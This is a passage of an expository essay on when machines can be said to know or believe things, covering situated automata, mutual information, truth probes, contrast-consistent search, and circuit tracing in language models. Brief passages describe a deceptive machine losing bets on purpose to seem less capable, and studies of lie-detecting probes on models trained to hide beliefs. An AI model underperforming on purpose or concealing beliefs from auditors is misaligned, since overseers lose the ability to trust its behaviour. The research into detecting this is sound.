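What the alarm knows also depends on which situations are possible. If someone paints the window shut, a stored 1 now means the door is open, although nothing in the alarm has changed. Fagin and colleagues give a similar example in which Alice sends Bob the message "Hello" over a line that may be down. If the message arrives, Bob knows the line is up, even though the message doesn't mention the line. If nothing arrives, he doesn't know the line is down, because Alice may not have sent anything.

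Fagin and colleagues call this kind of knowledge external. The alarm can't use it to answer questions, and they meant it as a tool for people who design systems. Rosenschein and Kaelbling point out in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (1986) that knowledge defined this way can satisfy the axioms of S5, a standard logic of knowledge, without the machine storing any sentences. In S5, anyone who knows P also knows that they know it, and anyone who doesn't know P knows that they don't. So an alarm that stores 1 knows that it doesn't know whether the door is open. McCarthy refused to ascribe to his thermostat any beliefs about its own beliefs, but on this definition it has them automatically. This is odd, but it is easier to accept because the knowledge is external.

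Robot builders had a practical reason to avoid stored sentences, since a robot that has to derive its conclusions one at a time may be too slow to steer. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) describes a compiler that does the reasoning in advance and produces a circuit that updates its state in a fixed time. In one example, a memory location holds two numbers. The pair (1, 14) means that Fred is at least 14, while any pair that starts with 0 gives no information about him. If everyone who is 18 can vote, then (1, 18) carries the information that Fred can vote, even though the machine contains no symbol for voting.

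If a location holds the value v and the circuit receives the input u, the location's next value is

f(u, v) = R(S(M_in(u) ∩ M(v))).

Here M(v) is the set of situations that v is meant to indicate, and M_in(u) is the corresponding set for the input u. The circuit keeps only the situations in both sets. S then gives the situations that could hold a moment later, and R gives a value that represents them. If the first value and every input are correct, every later value must be correct too.

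### "Had the number been composite"

Christiano's procedure for the number 113327 seems to apply the same idea. If a program C returns 1 for that number, and would have returned 0 had the number been composite, then C knows that the number is prime. But 113327 is prime in every possible situation, so by the definition above, every machine, including the burglar alarm and the program that always outputs 1, knows this in every state.

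The words "would have returned 0" are there to exclude such machines, but it is hard to say what they mean. According to the best-known philosophical account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, we test a claim about what would have happened by looking at the most similar possible situations in which the supposition is true. On Lewis's version, the claim is automatically true if there are no such situations. There is no possible situation in which 113327 is composite, so it is true that C would have returned 0 had 113327 been composite, and also true that it would have returned 1.

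Trying to imagine that 7 had divided 113,327 doesn't help much. In fact, the division leaves a remainder of 4, since 7 × 16,189 is 113,323. A program that does this division carries out many smaller steps. If we leave every step unchanged, the program still finds a remainder of 4, and its output doesn't change. If we alter a step, the output may change, but the supposition doesn't determine which step to alter.

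Claims of this kind are called *logical counterfactuals*, and there are several ways to replace or interpret them:

- **Change the number.** We can give C other numbers and see whether it returns 0 for the composite ones. This supposes nothing impossible, but the result depends on which numbers we try. If they are all even, a program that only checks the last digit will pass. And a single statement such as Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't come with an obvious set of alternatives.
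- **Change the program's intermediate results.** We can overwrite the remainder after the division by 7 with a 0 and see whether the output changes. This is also perfectly possible. But we must already know that this part of memory holds a remainder, so we need an interpretation of the program before we start.
- **Use a simplified theory.** McCarthy's approximate theories let us vary one quantity while holding the others fixed. A theory in which the output depends only on whether the number is prime gives a clear answer, but whether to accept that theory of C was the original question.
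- **Allow impossible situations.** Some philosophers admit situations in which arithmetic or logic fails. They then need a rule for deciding which of these situations are most like the real one.
- **Use an observer's uncertainty.** Someone who hasn't tested 113327 can treat both answers as open and ask how likely each would make an output of 1. This works for many programs, but a mathematician who is certain that the number is prime can't make the comparison, because she gives the alternative no probability at all.

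Christiano extended his procedure to uncertain beliefs. If C would "probably" have returned 0 for a composite number, we might say C knows that 113327 is probably prime. He didn't think this was a precise definition, and wasn't sure anyone could make it one. Of these options, changing the number seems best for a program that answers many similar questions, as long as we choose the alternative numbers before seeing what the program does with them.

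### Information that nothing uses

The definition has a different weakness for ordinary facts, because almost any physical object can carry information. In the series of posts *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asked what it would mean, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to build up in a region of a closed system. He explained his practical purpose in the discussion of the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). He would want to know if his robot vacuum cleaner had acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, but would worry less if it had only recorded videos of people. He also didn't want to rely on a machine's answers or bets, since a deceptive machine might lose money on purpose to seem less intelligent.

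Flint first considered a definition based on resemblance, in which knowledge builds up in a region if the region comes to look more like its surroundings. This definition misses the knowledge in a computer that stores a map of a coastline as a string of zeros and ones, because the string looks nothing like the coastline.

He then considered *mutual information*, which measures how much the state of one thing tells us about the state of another:

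I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

H is *entropy*, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions we need to identify a state. If the burglar alarm's four situations are equally likely, identifying the situation takes 2 questions, so H(X) is 2 bits. The stored number is 1 with probability 1/2, and 0 or 2 with probability 1/4 each, so H(Y) is 1.5 bits. The situation determines the number, so H(X, Y) is also 2 bits, and the mutual information is 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5 bits. This is half a bit less than H(X) because when the number is 1, which happens half of the time, we still need to ask which one is open.

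This measure works whatever code a machine uses, but it also applies to inert objects. Flint imagined a computer in a shipping container that uses a camera to find an object and records its position. The light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case, where it may knock an electron loose or break a chemical bond. Over time, the case also acquires a lot of information about where the object is. A rock similarly acquires information about what happens around it.

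Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, objected that this depends on what else we know. If we scramble a message by combining it with random bits, we can learn nothing about the message from the result unless we know something about those bits. Similarly, we may learn little about the object from the marks on the case if many unknown influences also left marks there. This is a good reason to doubt that the case carries as much information as Flint supposed. But even if a sheet of photographic film in the container carried a clear image of the object, we would still hesitate to say that the film knows where the object is.

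Flint's next proposal was to count only information in a machine's digital states, such as the contents of a computer's memory, and to ignore the exact positions of its atoms. This excludes the marks on the case, but not a camera that stores every image it takes. The camera has at least as much information about its surroundings as a computer that turns the same images into a model of them, because processing can't add information. So by this measure, the computer never gains knowledge by processing the images.

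He also tried requiring that knowledge affect action, so that a thing gains knowledge when its actions become better fitted to its particular environment. But a ship's crew might draw an accurate map of a coast, and the ship might sink before anyone uses the map. The requirement implies that the crew learned nothing, which seems wrong.

One reader accepted that a rock does know about human affairs, if we describe it in enough physical detail. Flint replied that he was looking for something that is ready for action as well as informative. The hard-work test gives plausible results in each of his cases. Finding the object in hours of video might take about as much work as looking around the container, and finding it from damage to the computer's case would take far more. Reading its position from the computer's memory takes almost none. Reading the ship's map is also much easier than surveying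 the coast, whether or not the ship sinks. Processing can therefore make information much easier to read even while reducing the amount of it. But the test doesn't give Flint the purely physical definition he wanted, because the amount of work depends on who is reading.

### Knowledge as freedom to act

When Christiano described his procedure, he mentioned a related idea, Scott Garrabrant's "knowledge is freedom". Garrabrant, who studies the theory of agents, had defined knowledge by what an agent could do, whether or not it actually does it.

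Let E be the set of possible environments, and let a *policy* be a rule that gives an action for each one. P is the set of policies that the agent could carry out. A fact is a function φ that sorts the environments into groups, such as those with a blue sky and those without. The agent knows the fact if it can choose any policy in P for each group and follow whichever one applies. In symbols, for every function c that assigns a policy in P to each value of the fact, the combined policy

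p(e) = c(φ(e))(e)

must also be in P.

Suppose the burglar alarm can either ring or stay silent. Of the 16 policies for the four situations, it can carry out only the 8 that treat "only the door open" and "only the window open" alike. It can't ring exactly when the door is open, so it doesn't know whether the door is open, though it does know how many things are open. When the stored number is 2, it also knows that the door is open, on the possible-situations definition. Garrabrant's definition concerns whether the agent can tell in general, and he would count this as partial knowledge.

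The definition has some strange results. An agent that can do only one thing, such as a rock, counts as knowing every fact, because combining its single policy with itself changes nothing. A reader suggested also requiring the agent to have policies that respond differently to different values of the fact, which would exclude the rock. Garrabrant also showed that no agent with a real choice can know its own action. If it did, it could follow the policy "press the green button if I press the red one, and otherwise press the red one", which is contradictory.

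This approach also has trouble with mathematical facts. Since 113327 is prime in every environment, any agent can "respond" to this fact by doing what it would have done anyway, so every agent counts as knowing it. If we add the reader's condition and keep "composite" as a possible value, no agent counts as knowing it, because there is no environment with that value for the agent to respond to differently.

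Garrabrant admitted that he didn't know what it means to say that an agent *could* follow a policy. This matters for the sinking ship, whose crew could have used their map if we ignore the storm, but not if the storm was certain to come.

### Why information is not yet belief

A machine that can use its information may still not believe anything. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) consider the argument that language models must have beliefs because they plainly know things, such as the capital of France. They answer that we can learn from something that knows nothing. A dictionary carries information about the world, and tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows any of it.

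Hofweber and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that a language model's internal states represent the world, but they argue that representing is not enough for belief. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective.

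Training on text alone doesn't seem to set this standard. Its aim is to make the model assign the right probabilities to possible next words. If a false but simple picture of the world helped with this more than a true one, the false picture would be doing what it was supposed to do. By this argument, even an accurate world model inside such a network wouldn't consist of beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that further training that rewards the model for being truthful can change this. Connecting the model to a camera or training it on text chosen because it is true might also change it.

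The argument assumes that a state's purpose is whatever training rewarded. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and had children, and a useful false belief could have helped them as much as a true one. If we say that human beliefs still aim at truth because they usually helped by being accurate, we could say the same of a text-trained model whose accurate states help it predict. Goldstein and Lederman would reject the requirement that beliefs aim at truth, because they hold that a system has beliefs if the best theory of its behaviour includes them. But Hofweber and colleagues are right that something can carry information without being capable of error, and the possible-situations definition makes error impossible.

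### Making room for error

On that definition, a machine knows P only if P is true in every situation that fits its state. So it can't know something false, which is right for knowledge but leaves no way to describe false belief. For example, when the control of McCarthy's electric blanket is in a draught in a warm room, we can't say it falsely believes the room is cold. Its state fits both a cold room and a draught, so it knows only that one or the other is present. We could redescribe every mistake in this way, but then nothing would count as an honest error, and we couldn't distinguish honest errors from lies.

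Rosenschein and Kaelbling partly answered this by distinguishing what a value is meant to indicate from what it actually correlates with. If the blanket's designer meant a certain signal to indicate a cold room, the signal is false when the room is warm. In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's update rule, incorrect inputs can introduce such errors. But nobody assigns meanings to the internal states of a trained neural network.

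*Teleological* theories replace the designer's intention with the state's function, which may come from training or natural selection. Hofweber and colleagues' standard of correctness works this way. It fits the blanket well, but it can give different answers for identical machines. Suppose two developers each train a model on the same true text, one because the text is true and the other because it was cheap. The models have the same weights and behave identically, yet by Hofweber and colleagues' argument, only the first seems to have beliefs.

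It may also be unclear what a state's function is. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that people giving feedback reward what they believe, which is not always true. If their beliefs never differed from the truth during training, the state's function could be to track either one, as with Friedl and colleagues' agent that predicts its evaluator.

We could instead make the definition probabilistic, and ascribe to a machine in state s the credence Pr(P | s). Suppose that the burglar alarm's window sensor misses an open window one time in ten, but never reports a shut window as open. If the window is open half of the time, independently of the door, then after a stored 0 the probability that the window is shut is

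0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91.

The alarm can now be wrong, since the window is open in about one in eleven of the cases where it stores a 0. But Rosenschein and Michal Irani, who developed a probabilistic version of situated automata, found that using probabilities made machines harder to design from separate parts. Something probable given the state of one part may be improbable once the other parts are considered. For example, we could add a draught detector that goes off 90% of the time when the window is open and 1% of the time when it is shut. If it goes off while the stored number is 0, and the two sensors err independently, the probability that the window is shut falls from 0.91 to 0.1. We then have to decide whether the belief that the window is shut belongs to the stored number or to the whole alarm. With the original definition, adding a part could never remove knowledge. To deal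 with this, Rosenschein and Irani had the designer state limits on how far certain probabilities could move.

The credence also depends on the house. If the window is open only one day in a hundred, a stored 0 makes the probability that it is shut about 0.999 instead of 0.91, though the alarm is the same. In both houses, the 0 multiplies the odds that the window is shut by ten. Turning this into a credence requires the prior odds, which the alarm doesn't store, so the interpreter supplies them from her own knowledge of the house.

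## Reading beliefs from neural networks: probes and circuits

We could interpret the burglar alarm because it stored a single number and we knew how its sensors worked. A language model produces thousands of numbers for every word it reads, and nobody chose what any of them should mean. To find beliefs among them, researchers look for patterns that match what is true, then test whether the model uses them.

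### Training a probe for truth

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of steps called layers, where each token can take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The revised lists are the model's activations. In "The earth is round", only the activations at "round" can reflect the whole sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reason that if the model stores a judgement about the sentence, we should look for it at the last word.

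A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a number between 0 and 1. If there were only two activations, a and b, the probe would be

p = σ(w₁a + w₂b + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and c = 0, the activations (1.5, 0.5) give σ(2.5) ≈ 0.92, while (−1, 1) give σ(−3) ≈ 0.05. The weights pick out a direction, and p rises as the activations move that way. Researchers train and test such a probe as follows:

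1. They collect statements that people know to be true or false, and label them 1 or 0.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last word in one layer.
3. They adjust the weights until the probe's outputs are as close as possible to the labels. The model doesn't change, and the probe never sees the text.
4. They test the probe on statements about a subject that they left out of the training.

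Azaria and Mitchell did this in 2023 with statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements, though their probes were small neural networks instead of weighted sums. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the procedure with the model LLaMA 30b, the probes classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on subject and layer.

Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on statements negated with "not". Probes that had scored 81 to 83% on scientific facts scored only 37 to 41% on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that completely ignored "not" would get a negated statement right whenever it got the original wrong, so it would score about 18%. These probes seem to have partly ignored it. Even after they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts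 rose only to between 53 and 60%.

More varied training data would probably help. *Truth is Universal* responds to the same failure with a new classifier, and reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies. Levinstein and Herrmann also raise an objection that better data can't fully answer. We can only train a probe on statements that we can label with confidence, and on those statements a probe that detected "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to check online" or "accepted by scientists" would score as well as one that detected truth. These probes would give different results only on disputed questions, where we would most like to know what the model believes but have no labels to check the probe against.

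### Searching without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels. They reasoned that a representation of truth should be consistent, because a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few other things inside a model would have this property. They called their method *contrast-consistent search*.

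For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one text that answers "yes" and another that answers "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is which word comes last. To remove it, they subtracted the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and did the same for the "no" texts. They then trained a linear probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

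L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here x⁺ is the "yes" text, x⁻ is the "no" text, and p is the probe's output. The first term is small when the two outputs add up to nearly 1. The second term penalizes a probe that makes the first term zero by always outputting 0.5. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 if the outputs are 0.9 and 0.2, and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 if both are 0.5.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It also did well in a test of what a model knows but doesn't say. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of the answers from a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9%, but the probe remained above 80%. (The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so they counted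 whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.)

Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that the probe's outputs are not credences, because training pushes them towards 0 or 1 however unsure the model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. They also tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50 and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score when we choose the better labelling. In two of the three layers they tested, the probe's output was close to 1 for nearly every sentence without a "not" and close to 0 for nearly every sentence with one. The probe was detecting negation, even though subtracting the averages was supposed to hide it.

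*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe that tracks truth gets no lower loss than one that tracks any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as 1 if it contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Suppose a probe outputs h for the "yes" text and 1 − h for the "no" text. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of the two outputs is 0. So the loss is as small as it can be, whatever h is.

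The theorem doesn't establish that a linear probe can express every such rule, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds by using prompts that contained film reviews and adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each at random. In many runs the probe perfectly predicted which word they had added, and its accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. They then added a more natural distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probe predicted her opinion instead. They concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, and expected more sophisticated methods to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

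*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal) extended the method to check whether a model's representations remain consistent when a statement's polarity is reversed. More consistency checks will rule out more wrong features, but they can't rule out a consistent falsehood, and Alice may be perfectly consistent.

### Four standards for a belief

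In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) responded to these failures by proposing four standards that a representation should meet to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that what we decode is mostly true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. We can measure it by the share of correct classifications or, for credences, by a score that rewards honest probabilities. One such score is 1 − (1 − x)² if the statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false, where x is the credence. Suppose a model plays a medieval astronomer so thoroughly that one internal direction represents what he would accept on every subject and determines what the model writes. This representation could meet the other three standards but would fail this one. A model that had learned only falsehoods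 would also fail. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this drawback because it is much easier to test whether a belief is true than whether it is reasonable.

*Coherence* requires that the decoded beliefs fit together. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief. The same decoding should also work for sentences joined by "and" or "or". We can test this without knowing which of the joined sentences are true. For example, the model should believe that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd. A representation that ignores "not" fails this standard, even if it is accurate for simple sentences on every subject and the model relies on it.

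*Uniformity* requires the same way of decoding to work across subjects. We can measure it by training a probe on statements about cities and testing it on statements about numbers. If a model marked truths about cities along one direction and truths about numbers along another, each representation could be accurate, coherent and used by the model, but a probe for one would fail on the other. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence that real models do something like this. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction of truth seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

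The uniformity standard concerns the interpreter's convenience more than the model. We wouldn't say that a person lacked beliefs because their brain stored geography and arithmetic differently, and Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the requirement is pragmatic. Uniformity matters because we want to read beliefs on subjects where we have no labels.

The last standard, *use*, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output, in the way one relies on a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper gives an example that fails this standard. An uncle is always wrong about stocks, and his nephew makes accurate forecasts by reversing everything he says. The forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys stocks according to what he himself believes. A probe could likewise turn a model's activations into true statements that play no part in anything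 the model does.

### Why use requires intervention

Watching a model run can't settle whether it uses a representation. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, a and b, and both are 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The later layers use only a, and output "true" when it is positive. A probe that reads either number is right every time. Since the two numbers always agree, more examples of the same kind can't show which one the model uses. But if we set b to −1 while the model processes a true statement, its output stays the same, and if we set a to −1, its output changes.

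Marks and Tegmark ran a test of this kind on a real model, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe. They asked the model whether statements like "Paris is in France" were true, changed its activations along the direction they had identified, and checked whether its answers got worse. A large enough change in any direction might make a model's answers worse, so a good test also moves the activations equally far in a random direction for comparison.

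Predicting the effect is harder when the question is less direct. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Pushing its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood might make it choose the newspaper. This prediction assumes that the model is trying to give good advice. If it were trying to get the user wet, true beliefs about umbrellas would be just as useful to it, but removing them would have a different effect. So we still have to make assumptions about a model's goals, even when we can look inside it.

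Intervention helps with the problem of error, which the possible-situations definition of knowledge left unsolved. If a model's internal state marks a true sentence as false, and the model then acts as though the sentence were false, we can say the model is mistaken.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A probe finds one representation, while a circuit ascription also identifies the steps by which several representations lead to an answer. The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

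The researchers first built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, whose activity breaks down into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, grouped similar ones, and traced which groups influenced which. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that prepare the model to name a capital. Together, these two groups activated features that favour the word "Austin". A weaker route also led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", without passing through the Texas features.

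They then tested this account by changing the original model's activations. They suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Adding features for Georgia instead produced "Atlanta", and adding features for the Byzantine Empire, at greater strength, produced "Constantinople".

This supports ascribing two beliefs to the model while it processes this sentence: that Dallas is in Texas, and that the capital of Texas is Austin. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing Texas with California shouldn't have produced Sacramento. The evidence for the second belief is stronger, because the swaps show that this step turns whichever state is present into its capital. The evidence for the first is that the word "Dallas" activates the Texas features and the answer depends on them,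 but a loose association between Dallas and Texas might have the same effect. To test this, we should check whether "the city just across the border from Texas" also activates the Texas features and leads the model to answer "Austin".

Tracing one sentence doesn't justify ascribing to the model every conclusion it could reach by combining two facts, because one trace doesn't show how often models combine them. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

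The labels in this example came from other texts, and the researchers then used them to predict what a swap would do. The researchers knew that Sacramento is the capital of California, but they didn't put this knowledge into the model, which had to supply the answer after the swap. The labels are therefore more like a key for reading the model's internal states than a stored list of answers.

### How powerful may the translation be?

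In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a test for whether a probe computes an answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Suppose we train a probe to predict each word's part of speech from a model's activations. We then give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train an identical probe to predict those labels. The model can't have learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang called this a *control task*, and they called the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task *selectivity*. They found that linear probes did about as well as more powerful probes on the real task but much worse on the random labels, which the more powerful probes could predict almost as well as the real ones.

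*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventions don't remove this problem, even though they test what the model does. In one of its examples, a model should complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second one named. To test whether a network runs this algorithm, we choose a translation that turns its activations into a new list of numbers, and specify which of these hold the variable. We then run the network on two sentences, copy those numbers from one run into the other, translate back, and let the network finish. If the variable differs between the two sentences, the network should now name the other person. The score is the proportion of cases in which the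 network's answer after the copying matches the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task by this criterion. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can;
- every input leaves a different state in each layer;
- some state in each layer leads to each possible output;
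- the network has enough neurons to match the parts of the algorithm.

The proof works because the state then determines the input, and the input determines every variable in any algorithm. A translation of unlimited power can therefore itself compute the variable from the state. After the copying, it can choose a state that makes the network give the required answer. Chalmers's machine that stored all its inputs posed the same problem.

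The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but Sutter and colleagues also trained powerful translations on language models whose weights were still random, and scored 100% on sentences they had set aside. These models had learned nothing, so the translation must have been solving the task. The researchers could also align the algorithm with small trained models that never learned the task, although less accurately. In the largest model, which has 410 million parameters, the most powerful translation worked almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear translation came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and it improved roughly as the model did.

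One precaution is to allow only linear translations, as we allowed the interpreter of the prime-number programs only ten divisions. Another is to run the same procedure on an untrained network, and distrust the result if the score is just as high. The "dilemma" in the title is that models may also store information in ways that no linear translation can read, and nobody has a principled rule for how much more powerful a translation to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some reassurance, reporting that nobody then knew of a pretrained large language model with a causal variable in non-linear form. But researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences, so by allowing only linear translations we assume, perhaps wrongly, that large models usually store information linearly.

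Even a limited translation may not give a unique result. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual standards. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. More than one algorithm matched the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

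Suppose a network turns on a light when exactly one of two doors is open. One explanation is that it checks that at least one door is open and that they are not both open. Another is that it checks separately for "only the front door" and "only the back door". Only the first explanation would lead us to ascribe to some intermediate state the belief that at least one door is open. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. That would satisfy Christiano, but not someone who wants to know what the network believed when it turned on the light.

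### Christiano's matrix

In the examples so far, the interpreter knew what to look for, such as truth, a state or the order of two names. Christiano considered a program that reasons in an unfamiliar way. It forecasts events, such as whether the stock market will rise today, by filling in a table of numbers. Each row and each column stands for a proposition, and the entry where they meet is meant to be the probability that both propositions are true. The program has some rules that the table must satisfy. For example, a proposition can't be more probable than one it implies. Among the tables that satisfy the rules, the program picks the one with the largest determinant (a number that we can calculate from any square table) and reads off its forecast.

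A small version shows that this odd procedure can give sensible answers. Let T be something known to be true, and M the proposition that the market rises, with probability p. The table is

| | T | M |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | p |
| **M** | p | p |

Its determinant is 1 × p − p × p = p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 1/2. We can add the proposition B, that a budget passes, with probability q. If the market can rise only when the budget passes, the determinant of the larger table is p(q − p)(1 − q). The three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3, which makes p = 1/3 and q = 2/3. The forecast falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is reasonable because three combinations of M and B are possible and the market rises in only one of them.

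Someone who opened the program would see unlabelled rows of numbers. To learn that the program assigns the budget a 2/3 chance of passing, she needs a bridging hypothesis about which row stands for which proposition. Christiano thought that an argument for why the procedure works might be much harder to find than the procedure itself, so she would have to learn to trust it from its successful forecasts.

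Christiano hoped that the right labels would explain both the program's rules and its success. If the rows stand for T, M and B, and the real world tends to fit tables with large determinants, then the program obeys its rules because they are facts about those propositions, and its forecasts come true for the same reason. If she swapped the labels of M and B, one of the rules would seem to mean that the budget can pass only if the market rises. That is false, so she would need a separate explanation for why the program obeys it. Christiano expected that, with enough rules, the correct labels would give the simplest overall account, but he admitted that he had no formal theory of reasoning to prove this. Still, we can trust the label "Texas" in the Dallas circuit for a similar reason, because it explains both which texts activate the features and what happens when researchers replace them.

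### Readers that answer in words

Chalmers's log of everything a system believes and wants would need many such labels. He calls the attempt to produce this log *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining a system's mechanisms in terms of its attitudes to propositions. He says no broad and reliable techniques for it exist yet.

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) take a first step by treating each neuron as a reason for or against a proposition. For example, in a network that recognises handwritten digits, a neuron may be a reason to think that an image shows a 3. To measure its strength, we weight each image in a sample by e raised to the neuron's activation on it, and calculate the factor by which this multiplies the odds that an image from the sample shows a 3. The strength is half the natural logarithm of that factor, so a neuron with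 a strength of 2.36 multiplies the odds by e⁴·⁷², or about 112.

They tested these readings by intervention. For each digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that gave the strongest evidence against it and changed their activations to push the network away from that answer. This worked every time for nine of the ten digits. Pushing the network towards a chosen digit is a harder test, because most disturbances will produce some wrong answer but few will produce a particular one. This succeeded about 60% of the time for seven of the digits. However, the method can only assess propositions that the interpreter supplies, so it misses any belief she doesn't think to test.

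Adam Karvonen and colleagues avoided this limit in *Activation Oracles* (2025) by training a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. This oracle could recover facts that further training had put into the other model, even when those facts didn't appear in the text that model was processing. But the oracle is far more powerful than a linear probe and has learned a great deal about the world, so we need to check that its answers come from the activations and aren't guesses.

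A model that answers questions about another model's activations, which we can call the reader, might guess from the question alone. To test for this, we can give it activations from an unrelated text and see whether its answers are still as good. The reader might also recover the text from the activations and work out the answer itself, as it easily could for the sentence about Dallas. Teaching the other model an arbitrary fact helps, since the reader can't infer the fact from the text. If the reader gives the same answer for an otherwise identical model that never learned the fact, it is guessing.

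We can also change the activations. After researchers replace the representation of Texas with one of California, the model should output "Sacramento", and a reader that reports what the model currently represents should answer "California" when asked for the state. A reader that only reconstructs the sentence would still answer "Texas", because the sentence still mentions Dallas.

All these tests rely on cases where we already know what the model represents, and a method for reading beliefs can pass them and still fail on beliefs that a model conceals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a test of lie-detecting probes on kinds of lie absent from their training. The test counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly, so the labels cover only lies the model was told to tell.

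Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to go beyond such lies by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirming the beliefs from the models' written reasoning. When a prompt led models to lie, detectors based on their activations worked better on more capable models. The same detectors did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). Part of its advantage came from how Cooney chose the models, since a hidden belief counted as confirmed only if it appeared in that reasoning.

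## Logical omniscience: why not every consequence is believed

Suppose a researcher's tools work perfectly and show that a model believes that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. It follows that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. She may want to add this to her list of the model's beliefs without looking inside the model again, since nobody could sensibly accept the first two statements and reject the third. But if she adds everything that follows from the model's beliefs, her list will never end and will include statements that no mathematician has managed to prove.

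### Four versions of omniscience

People use "logical omniscience" for several claims about an agent, which are easy to confuse:

- It believes every logical truth, however long and complicated.
- It believes everything that follows from its beliefs taken together. This is *closure* under logical consequence.
- If it believes p, and also believes that if p then q, it believes q. This is closure under believed implication.
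- If two statements are true in exactly the same possible situations, it believes both or neither.

Closure under logical consequence implies the other three, because a logical truth follows from any set of beliefs, q follows from p and "if p then q", and equivalent statements follow from each other.

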